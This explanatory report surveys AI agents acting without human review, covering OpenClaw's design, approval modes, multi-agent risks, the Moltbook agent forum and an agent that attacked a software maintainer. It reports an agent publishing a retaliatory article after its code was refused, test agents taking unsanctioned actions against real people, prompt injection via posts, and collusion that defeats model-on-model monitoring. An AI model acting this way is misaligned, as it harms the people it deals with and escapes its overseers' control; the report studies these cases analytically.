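# AI agents acting in social, economic and political life without human mediation

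## What it means for an AI agent to act without human mediation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it acts towards a goal as well as producing text. The tools may include a web browser, an email account, a payment service or a computer's command line. An agent can use them to post on a forum, place an order, answer a letter or fill in a government form. Human mediation means that a person reviews, approves or carries out such an act before it takes effect. Software that lets agents act without human mediation is free to download.

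The people and organisations behind an agent have different roles. The developer trained the model the agent uses. The operator set the agent up and keeps it running. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and is often also the operator, as when someone runs their own assistant on a home computer. An unsanctioned action is one the operator neither asked for nor allowed. It is often hard to tell whether an action is unsanctioned, because operators tend to give broad instructions.

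### How an agent works

OpenClaw is a useful example because it is free, open-source software that runs on an ordinary computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. The program sends requests to an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, and its operator talks to it through messaging apps like Telegram or Signal. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a measure of interest rather than installations.

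A language model by itself only produces text. *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes how the software around the model turns some of that text into actions. When a message arrives, the software gathers everything the model will read, called the context, which includes standing instructions, descriptions of skills, saved notes and the conversation so far. The model reads the context and produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, open a page or send a message. The software checks that the request has the right form, carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next pass. The cycle repeats until the model ends its turn or time runs out. The default limit is 48 hours per attempt, and the operator can remove it.

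A user might ask an agent to book a plumber for Thursday. The agent may search the web, open several pages, write to two firms, read their replies and accept the cheaper offer. The user chose the goal, but the agent chose every step, including what to tell the firms.

The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent's memory consists of files. OpenClaw stores them as plain text in a folder, with one file for lasting facts and decisions and others for dated daily notes. Another file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and manner of speaking, and the agent reads it at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a university research group that runs such agents. An operator can read these files. The agent can also edit its notes, so its later conduct depends partly on text that no person wrote.

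So far the loop needs a message to start it. A heartbeat, a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals to look for something to do, removes that need. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* says that, as of November 2026, first-time setup creates a scheduled job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes when the agent is idle. This gives the agent up to 48 chances a day to act without anyone having written to it. OpenClaw's template instructions suggest that the agent get in touch if an important email has arrived or an appointment is less than two hours away, and keep quiet at night. It may also do some work without asking, such as tidying its memory files and pushing its own changes to a code repository. If others share that repository, they will see the changes before the operator does.

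In this loop, the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page both reach the model as text in the same context, a weakness that matters for almost everything agents do in public. Attackers exploit it through prompt injection, placing text where an agent will read it and wording it so that the agent takes it as an instruction. Planting such text on the open web costs very little. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* gives results from a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, or one time in 200, against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. Within a model family, the more capable models resisted better. The contest counted an attack only if the agent did the harmful act and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful acts may have been higher.

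### Degrees of mediation

Human mediation is a matter of degree. At its strictest, a person approves each act before it happens. With less mediation, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. With less still, a person reads about the agent's actions afterwards, and with none, nobody checks them at all.

OpenClaw lets the operator choose when a person must approve a command. Its *Exec approvals* lists five modes for commands on the computer itself. "Deny" blocks every command, and "allowlist" runs only those on a list. "Ask" runs the listed commands and puts the rest to a person. "Auto" sends the rest to a reviewer first, which can allow a command once, refuse it or pass it to a person. "Full" runs commands without the ordinary prompts. It is the default on a normal machine, and the May 2026 version of *Exec approvals* called it "YOLO" mode. A sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running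 programs, starts from "deny", but the operator has to switch it on. Someone who installs OpenClaw and changes nothing has therefore given up approval of individual commands, perhaps without noticing.

Approval can also become a weaker check over time, because a person who tires of prompts can choose "Allow Always". For a command, this permission covers only the same command in the same folder, but for some external tools it covers any use of the tool, regardless of content. The sample settings in OpenClaw's documentation include such a permission for a tool named "publish_page", so an operator who grants it approves pages before they are written. However, if a command needs approval and nobody can be reached, the default is to refuse it.

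Having a person watch an automated system protects less than it seems to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a case from the 2003 Iraq war in which an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The system's operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted it.

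When people only read about an agent's actions afterwards, they can easily end up not reading about them at all. An OpenClaw heartbeat check, for example, can finish without messaging anyone, leaving the outcome in a run history that nobody has to open.

### Four questions to ask of any case

The word "autonomous" covers all of these arrangements, so it explains little about a particular case. It is more useful to ask who set the goal, who approved the act, who could have stopped it, and who is accountable for it.

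Asking about an agent's goal helps to reveal hidden human direction, since a startling post by an agent may be text that its operator dictated. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov wrote in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025) that no existing software agents set their own goals without an overall goal from their developers. But a goal can be so broad that it barely determines what the agent does, and several people may influence it. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each installation. If people with opposed interests can all write to the same agent, its goal may be whatever the last of them asked for.

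Approval can mean that a person reviewed the specific act or only that they gave a general permission weeks earlier. The power to stop an agent is of little use to someone who does not know that it is running. The person who is held responsible for an act, by paying for the damage or losing an account, may not be any of the people identified in the first three answers.

A small case from February 2026 shows that who set an agent's goal, who directed its actions, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for it can have different answers. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents, such as Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents may post. He later discovered that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. Luo had set a loose goal, but by his account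 he did not explicitly direct the agent to make the profile, which he said did not reflect him authentically. He could have stopped the agent at any moment if he had known what it was doing. It is much less clear who would be responsible to a person who had exchanged messages with the profile in good faith. The evidence that the agent acted on its own is Luo's word, and many other cases where only the operator holds the logs also depend on the operator's word.

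### What institutions assume of participants

Forums, shops, banks and public offices developed around human participants. Their rules depend on facts about people that hardly anyone thought to write down, because they were always true.

Online polls and public consultations count each participant as one person. Software is easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of running instances. Agents are also easy to start. Bau Lab describes a tool that launches an OpenClaw agent on a rented machine with a single command. One operator could use it to enter a consultation as fifty commenters, each with its own memory and SOUL.md, and a check for identical wording would not catch them.

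Many services are free or cheap because using them takes effort. Restaurants accept bookings without a deposit partly because phoning many of them is tedious. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Each booking is harmless, but if many people used such assistants, reservations would become worthless. They see a more serious version of this problem in banking. Banks depend on customers who leave their savings where they are when a rival offers slightly more, and agents that find better rates and move the money for them could help set off a run.

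Courts and complaints desks assume that someone can be held to account. Suppose an agent reads a web page with planted instructions and sends its principal's customer list to a stranger. Everyone involved has a partial defence. The author of the page never touched the operator's computer, the operator gave no such order, the developer can point to a model that resists most such attacks, and the people who wrote the agent software gave it away for free. Hammond and colleagues describe the legal position of agents, both for contracts and for harm, as underdeveloped, and add that a deployer can create an agent remotely and delete it as easily. Once the agent is deleted, there may be no way to tell whom to ask about what it did.

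The assumption that acts happen at human speed was publicly proved wrong well before language models existed. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the trading records of the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even when falling prices were causing the heavy trading. The contract lost 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, prices steadied, and the contract rose 6.4 percent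 over the next 23 minutes. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40.

The press put much of the blame on high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last remaining buy orders before slower traders could. People had set the goal and started the selling program. Another machine stopped the fall by pausing trading, following a rule that people had written beforehand. People understood what had happened only much later. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, from the US regulator of futures markets, dates the final findings to September 30, nearly five months after the event. Kirilenko and colleagues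 recommend more such pauses, which suit an exchange because every order passes through one system. Agents that write emails and fill in web forms have no equivalent place where anyone could halt them all.

### What can go wrong when agents meet

Testing any single trading program would probably not have revealed the danger of the May 2010 flash crash, which came from how unrelated programs affected one another. Several agents that affect one another form a multi-agent system. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such systems by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

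Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To demonstrate it, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Each model learned its own rules properly, but the two sets of rules were incompatible. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in 2.

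Conflict arises between agents whose goals partly differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in which some agent could have done better without making the others worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024), 15 language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from running out in only 54 percent of runs.

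Collusion is cooperation, usually secret and at a third party's expense, that other people have good reason not to want. The textbook case is sellers acting together to keep prices high. Collusion also threatens AI safety work, because several methods for controlling AI systems use one model to check another and fail if the two cooperate.

The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may well manage a simulated lake better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, but they do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where greater ability can make the outcome worse. Making each agent obedient does not prevent conflict, because an agent may serve its principal faithfully and still fight the agents of other principals if the principals want incompatible things.

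Their report adds seven conditions that make all these failures more likely: information that only some agents hold, errors that spread through networks, competition that rewards ruthless behaviour, feedback loops, promises that nobody can trust or revoke, abilities and goals that appear only in groups, and new opportunities for attackers. To illustrate the effect of competition, they cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which each generation of agents could inherit successful strategies from the previous one. Groups of Claude models continued to cooperate 80 to 90 percent of the time. Groups of GPT-4 began near 70 percent and declined, and groups of Gemini models often fell below 60 percent. The behaviour of a population of agents may therefore depend on which developer's models people choose.

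Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, study the same problem at the scale of a society. They call a risk systemic if the harm can reach a large part of society, and emergent if it comes from the interaction of the parts and nobody could deduce it from the parts alone. They use two invented scenarios. In an electricity grid run by trading agents, they identify herding, where many agents buy or sell at once and prices swing; tacit collusion; chaotic prices caused by the mixture of different kinds of agent; and forms of communication that the agents develop among themselves. In social welfare, they describe "implicit social scoring", which they connect with norms that emerge among agents. The scenarios illustrate what could happen without estimating how likely it is. Some of the patterns have precedents. Trading programs deepened the 2010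 flash crash, and Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose at German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 and had a single close competitor.

Some systemic harms are sudden, such as a blackout. Darius and colleagues also describe slow erosion, such as the contribution of ranking algorithms to growing social polarisation. Slow erosion is harder to trace by asking about single acts, because many small delegations to agents may still add up to a loss of human influence even if each one has a known goal and a willing principal.

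## Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents may post

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people may only read. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on January 28, 2026. It resembles Reddit, with topic groups called submolts and a score on every post, and within a week it had a claimed 1.5 million agents. It looked to many people like a society of agents acting on their own, and researchers still disagree about how much of the activity was autonomous.

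An agent also built most of the site. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht installed OpenClaw on a new computer, named the agent Clawd Clawderberg in tribute to Meta's chief executive, and described to it a network where only agents could post directly. He said he had written none of the code.

To take part, a person sets up an agent, usually in OpenClaw, and claims it with a post on X. The agent then follows SKILL.md, a file of instructions that Moltbook supplies. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the file sets a minimum of four hours between visits and suggests topics, such as life as an agent or something the agent has helped "your human" with. The heartbeat starts each visit, and the agent reads some posts and decides whether to write one, without needing anyone's approval.

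Within days, agents appeared to be debating whether they were conscious, writing manifestos against humanity and proposing a language that people could not read. They also appeared to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt. Elon Musk called this the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence (Huamani 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Associated Press). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but later described it as a "dumpster fire".

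### The exposed database

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined the site a few days after it opened. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how they found, within minutes, a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what each visitor may see. Moltbook had not turned on those restrictions, so the key gave access to everything in the database, including private messages and every agent's credentials.

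The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. That average is misleading because nothing limited how many agents one person could register. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million. If the total included them, his test of the site accounted for about two thirds of the listed agents. Li counted only 55,932 agents that wrote anything in the first two weeks.

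The database also undermined the rule that only agents may post. Anyone could publish as an agent by sending the site a simple web request, and Moltbook had no way to check whether a model had written the text. Until the early hours of February 1, anyone could rewrite existing posts, as Nagli proved by changing one. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Even the account name on a post from those first days is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it.

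### Li's test of timing

Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to distinguish autonomous posts from human-prompted ones by their timing. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the intervals less even.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. If an agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, the mean is 4.0 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours, and the coefficient is about 0.02. Another agent posts equally often but less evenly, with gaps of 0.1, 12, 0.1 and 3.8 hours. The mean is still 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.9 hours and the coefficient is about 1.2. Posts made at random times would give a coefficient near 1.

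Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from fourteen days and calculated the coefficient for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Li classified agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a value above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 percent of the agents were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and 29.9 percent were unclear. The other 82 percent of authors had posted too little to classify.

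Even timing is not reliable evidence of autonomy. A person can dictate every word of a post and schedule it, and a simple script on a timer also looks autonomous by this measure. The median agent in the autonomous group published 11.3 posts a day, but visits four hours apart allow only six, so many of these agents either visited more often or did not follow Moltbook's schedule at all.

The method can just as easily err in the other direction, because an agent that wakes on time may decide not to post. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its visits, its coefficient is about √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits would score 0.71 and fall in the unclear group, even though no person had intervened. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to count as autonomous.

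Li compared timing with two other signals that should also go along with human influence. One was content, such as promotional language or phrases reporting a completed task. The other was the owner's account on X, where a lack of followers might point to a throwaway account. Neither was significantly associated with timing, and both scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Li concludes that the signals capture different sides of human involvement. That may be true, but one would also expect this result if timing did not measure human involvement very well.

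### What the shutdown can prove

Li's case has no support from the other signals and depends on an unplanned shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and cancelled every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it returned on February 3. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, well above the overall share. Li takes this as confirmation that the agents with irregular timing were the ones people were directing.

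However, if every agent needed a person to reconnect it, the first to return would be those with attentive owners, who may not have written their agents' posts. Li also gives two incompatible accounts of the return. In one, human-influenced agents came back first. In the other, heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before their owners did. Li uses the second account to explain why 47.9 percent of active agents looked autonomous between February 3 and 6.

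The dates are uncertain too. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Li's introduction gives the start as February 1, which would fit 44 hours. Either way, the site should have been down on February 2, but Li counts 101 comments from four busy accounts that day. Li says the work took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors.

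The shutdown itself may have created some of the irregularity it is used to explain. An agent that posts 30 times, exactly four hours apart except for one 44-hour gap while the site was down, has a coefficient above 1.3 and so counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but not the gap left by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, it could help explain why early returners looked so irregular and why more agents looked autonomous in three-day windows after the restart. The 15.3 and 54.8 percent figures are therefore better read as describing posting rhythms than as counting independent agents.

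### Where the viral posts came from

Li also searched for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines, checked the timing of the author who introduced each one, and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First author's timing | Share before the shutdown, relative to after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably started by a person |
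| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2 times | Probably started by a person |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9 times | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6 times | Mixed |

Li emphasizes that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence. Only four of the first authors had been classified by timing, and so few of the classified agents were autonomous that four picked at random would include none about half the time. The conclusion about hostility to humans rests entirely on its decline after the shutdown. Talk of "my human" also fell steeply, which Li attributes to a disruption to the platform's suggestions, so a decline need not mean that people had stopped prompting.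 Fashions on a new forum also fade by themselves. Li adds that the founding post of Crustafarianism, which announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, reads like human composition, but language models can easily write this kind of absurd humour.

Evidence about individual posts is more convincing. Whatever the share of autonomous agents on the site, people were behind several of the most striking examples of apparent agent independence. According to Business Today (2026), *MIT Technology Review* found that a person posing as a bot wrote the post Karpathy had shared, which called for private spaces where people could not watch. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people used the site's security flaws to stage another famous post, which seemed to rally agents to invent a secret language. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,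 an AI safety organisation, found that several other viral screenshots led back to marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

The question is harder for an ordinary post. The operator may have typed the text, told the agent what to write about, or only described its personality in SOUL.md weeks earlier. The topic may also have come from Moltbook's file. All four could produce the same post. The best evidence would be a record on the operator's computer showing whether a message or a timer started the session, but outsiders rarely see one. The same difficulty comes up with MJ Rathbun, an agent that pressured a volunteer software maintainer.

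In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. They infer that people were running most of the agents interactively. But OpenClaw often runs on its owner's computer, and switching those computers off at night would produce a similar pattern.

### How much the agents interacted

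Posts drew comments quickly, but conversations rarely followed. Zhang and colleagues measured a median of 16 seconds to the first comment. In their data, 88.8 percent of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment, and only 4.1 percent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. Li put this last share at about 1 percent, compared with 20 to 30 percent in typical human networks. However, Li had full text for only about a ninth of all comments and must have missed many replies.

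*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) gathered 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the forum's first twelve days. This more complete collection confirms that most threads are shallow. Zhang and colleagues had found no thread deeper than four levels, but Brach and colleagues found one that reached 31. Such deep threads were rare, and most comments replied directly to the post, compared with about 60 percent on Reddit.

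What this shows about agents depends on how "social" is defined. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) defines it as sustained exchange in which participants respond to one another, and suggests two explanations for its near absence. Moltbook may be a superficial imitation of human social media, or agents may be social in ways that don't resemble conversation. Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, argue that comparing agents with humans is not very useful, because agents have different motives and ways of communicating.

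The site's design explains much of the pattern without any theory of agent society. An agent starts up, sees whatever is new, comments and stops, and it does not remember which agents it met unless it has saved a note. Li found that 85.9 percent of first contacts between agents came through new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) warns that human prompts and platform features may have produced the patterns it measured, and calls Moltbook a hybrid of people and AI.

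In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million Moltbook posts by about 185,000 active agents. As in human communities, a few agents did much of the posting, a few posts received much of the attention, and interest in each post faded over time. These patterns are weak evidence that the agents form a society, because populations whose members hardly converse can show them too.

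*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found better signs that agents influenced one another. The agents responded strongly to upvotes, adopted the norms of particular submolts, and enforced those norms on others. They also strayed from their declared personalities and showed little emotional reciprocity. If agents write more of whatever earns upvotes, whoever controls the upvotes can influence what they write.

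### Manipulation and its audience

People appear to have controlled much of the activity. Li found that four accounts, named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 32.4 percent of all comments in the early data, nearly all of them on February 5. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although the comments varied enough that there could have been several operators. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate text, in 13.7 percent of agents. One operation published the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names.

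Zhang and colleagues report that manipulative posts scored six times as high as normal ones, and conclude that the site rewarded attacks. But three of the four highest-scoring posts, which urged agents to free themselves from human control, came from the accounts EnronEnjoyer, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Each post had more than 580,000 points, though the dataset contained fewer than 28,000 agents. Another popular post explained how to cheat the voting system. The scores may therefore reflect rigged voting much more than what agents like. The gap in comments was smaller, with manipulative posts attracting about twice as many as others.

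Zhang and colleagues classified 17 percent of agents' responses to manipulative posts as philosophical engagement, 7.5 percent as warnings or reports, and 4.9 percent as compliance. They suggest that training models to be thoughtful in conversation inclines them to discuss a harmful idea when they should be wary of it.

A post on Moltbook can also carry a prompt injection, which matters most when the agent reading it has access to its owner's email or files. One account hid a line in a post that asked agents to reply with a code word, which would reveal which agents obeyed. While the database was open, anyone could have put instructions into posts that thousands of agents were already reading.

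Agents also disclosed sensitive information without being attacked. Brach and colleagues found passwords, access keys and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in public posts, in a part of the site that drew no headlines. Some may have been fake, but few owners would knowingly publish real ones, so the leaks are modest evidence that nobody was reviewing what these agents wrote.

### Singularity or theatre

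Musk spoke of Moltbook as an early stage of AI escaping human limits. *MIT Technology Review* called it "AI theater", and Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes the magazine's judgement that even the posts bots wrote were "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same article, Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

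The first reading relied heavily on posts that turned out to be staged and on a registration count that one researcher could inflate by a million. The forum's tone does not support it either. Brach and colleagues classified two thirds of posts as neutral and found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 posts. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that models are trained on Reddit and a great deal of science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce a Reddit comment full of AI clichés.

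Greyling's version overstates human control. People set up every agent, but an OpenClaw agent on a heartbeat needs no instruction for each post, and people are unlikely to have directed millions of comments one at a time. Stewart's description seems closer to the evidence, with some text written by people, some by AI, and some by AI on a topic that a person chose.

Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* asks whether agents' posts have real causes and effects, leaving aside whether the agents mean what they write. For example, an agent's complaint about working on a cryptocurrency site has a real cause if the agent is in fact working on one. By this test a leaked password matters more than a manifesto, because someone can use it. The posts could also affect future models, since developers train them on text from the web. Brach and colleagues trained a small model on Moltbook posts, and its score on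 a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6 to as low as 18.7 percent. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to about 21 percent, so most of the drop had little to do with agents having written the posts.

### Meta's purchase and the new terms

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr and had not disclosed the price. In its statement, Meta spoke of "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses".

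Days later the site replaced its five short rules with formal terms of service. AiNews reports that these make users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. According to Digital Today, the terms also state that agents have no legal rights. Owners are therefore responsible for a post even if they never saw it, Moltbook's file suggested the topic and a stranger's post influenced the wording. The site can still halt all agents at once by cancelling their credentials, as it did in February.

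Moltbook has also tried to keep people out. Since February, an agent has had to solve a garbled maths puzzle about lobsters before it can post, in less time than a person would need to read it. A person can get past this check by using a script that sends the puzzle to a model. The forum was still running in late 2026. In June it listed 2.9 million registered agents and described about 207,000 of them as human-verified.

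## Two agents that pressured volunteer software maintainers

Agents on Moltbook mostly addressed one another, but in open-source software they deal with people who can refuse them. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and change, and volunteers called maintainers look after much of it. A stranger who wants to improve a project submits a proposed change, called a pull request. A maintainer reads it and either merges it into the project or closes it. Often the maintainer knows only the stranger's account name and record of earlier contributions.

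This openness takes up maintainers' time, because checking a change can take longer than writing one. According to PC Gamer, the volunteers who maintain the charting library matplotlib have faced a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code, some pasted in by people and some submitted directly by agents. Accepting a harmful change can also do damage far beyond the project, because other programs build on open-source libraries and install their updates. Harmful code in a small project may reach thousands of computers whose owners have never heard of it, which security specialists call a supply-chain attack.

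People pressured maintainers for this purpose before agents could. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool that depended largely on one volunteer. Other accounts, probably also invented, complained about slow progress until the volunteer shared control with Jia Tan. Early in 2024, after more than two years of work, Jia Tan slipped a backdoor into the software. The engineer Andres Freund ended the campaign when he investigated why remote logins were taking about half a second too long and found the backdoor.

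### The code that matplotlib refused

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, in response to a task the project had marked "Good first issue". The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the code was clearly AI-generated, and the account's profile had the crab and lobster emoji that OpenClaw users favour. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers, closed the pull request. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to an article it had just published on its blog.

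The article, dated February 11, named Shambaugh in its title and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite who feared competition. It presented the refusal as discrimination, using what Shambaugh, quoted in PC Gamer, called "the language of oppression".

The reasons for the refusal were more ordinary. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every new code contribution, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also written up this task to give a beginner practice on a real project, though describing the problem and measuring the possible gain took him longer than fixing it would have. An agent that solves the task uses up that opportunity and learns nothing lasting from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and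 varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code from anyone. One reader objected that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by giving that reason at the start. That may be true, but the maintainers would have had to evaluate the code first, and the policy exists to save them that work.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its article and readers had not seen his reply or the original discussion. This is an informal count by the target of the attack, and some of the commenters may themselves have been agents. The article persuaded people because it was well written and because checking its claims meant reading a technical thread that few would bother to open.

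Ars Technica, a technology site, then covered the dispute and attributed several sentences to Shambaugh that he had never written or said. His blog blocks AI programs, and he guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations, which it invented because it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations were AI fabrications. Shambaugh had wondered the day before how other AI systems would interpret the agent's accusations if they found them in a search. Within a day or so, false statements about him from two unrelated AI systems were circulating, one set of them in a respected publication.

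### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It was an OpenClaw agent with its own accounts, running on a sandboxed virtual machine so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator also protected themselves by switching between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did, but neither precaution protected the people the agent dealt with.

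By this account, the operator supervised the agent very little. They had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It ran on scheduled reminders and kept a blog about its work. The operator's messages were typically five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator tended to tell it to write its own reply. The operator said they had not ordered the attack on Shambaugh or read it before it was published. After the complaints began, they told the agent to act more professionally.

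The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to hold strong opinions, resist intimidation, champion free speech and not be unpleasant to people. The file did not mention retaliation or contain any of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. An agent with these instructions could well take a refusal as an attempt at intimidation and respond with a public argument. It is unclear from the file whether the operator or the agent wrote any given line, because OpenClaw lets agents rewrite their own personality files and the default version invites them to do so.

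### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted autonomously, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person had posed as an AI.

His best evidence for autonomy is that the agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing about eight hours in. A person would have needed sleep, so it is very unlikely that someone was doing everything by hand. The activity is weaker evidence against an operator who sent one short message at the right moment, because the rest of it would look the same. The combative personality file and the operator's description of their messages as brief and hands-off fit the first explanation, but both came from the operator.

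An operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it, and denying it anonymously would carry no risk. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the article appeared and, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the post, never explained why. They may have approved of what the agent did, or they may just not have been paying much attention. As with most Moltbook posts, only the operator has the records that would settle the question.

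The long run of activity is strong evidence against a person posing as an AI in this case. It is still possible, since Li estimates that people influenced more than half of the Moltbook agents whose timing could be classified.

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh argued that the first two explanations differ very little in practice, because even if a person gave the order, the agent carried it out. ChatGPT or Claude, he argued, would refuse such a request on their own websites. One reader objected that nobody would need to ask for a "hit piece", since a request for an emotional argument against discrimination would sound harmless and produce much the same text. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it also suggests that refusals are a poor defence against this kind of writing.

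The person attacked may find it hard to tell the two explanations apart, but they call for different remedies. If the operator ordered the attack, it was harassment by a person with a new tool, and finding that person would mostly solve the problem. If the agent retaliated because of a vague personality file and a refusal, many other operators could cause the same thing unintentionally, and identifying them afterwards would not prevent it.

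### A test agent that invented supporters

The second case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. On such a range, an agent works by itself over many steps to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

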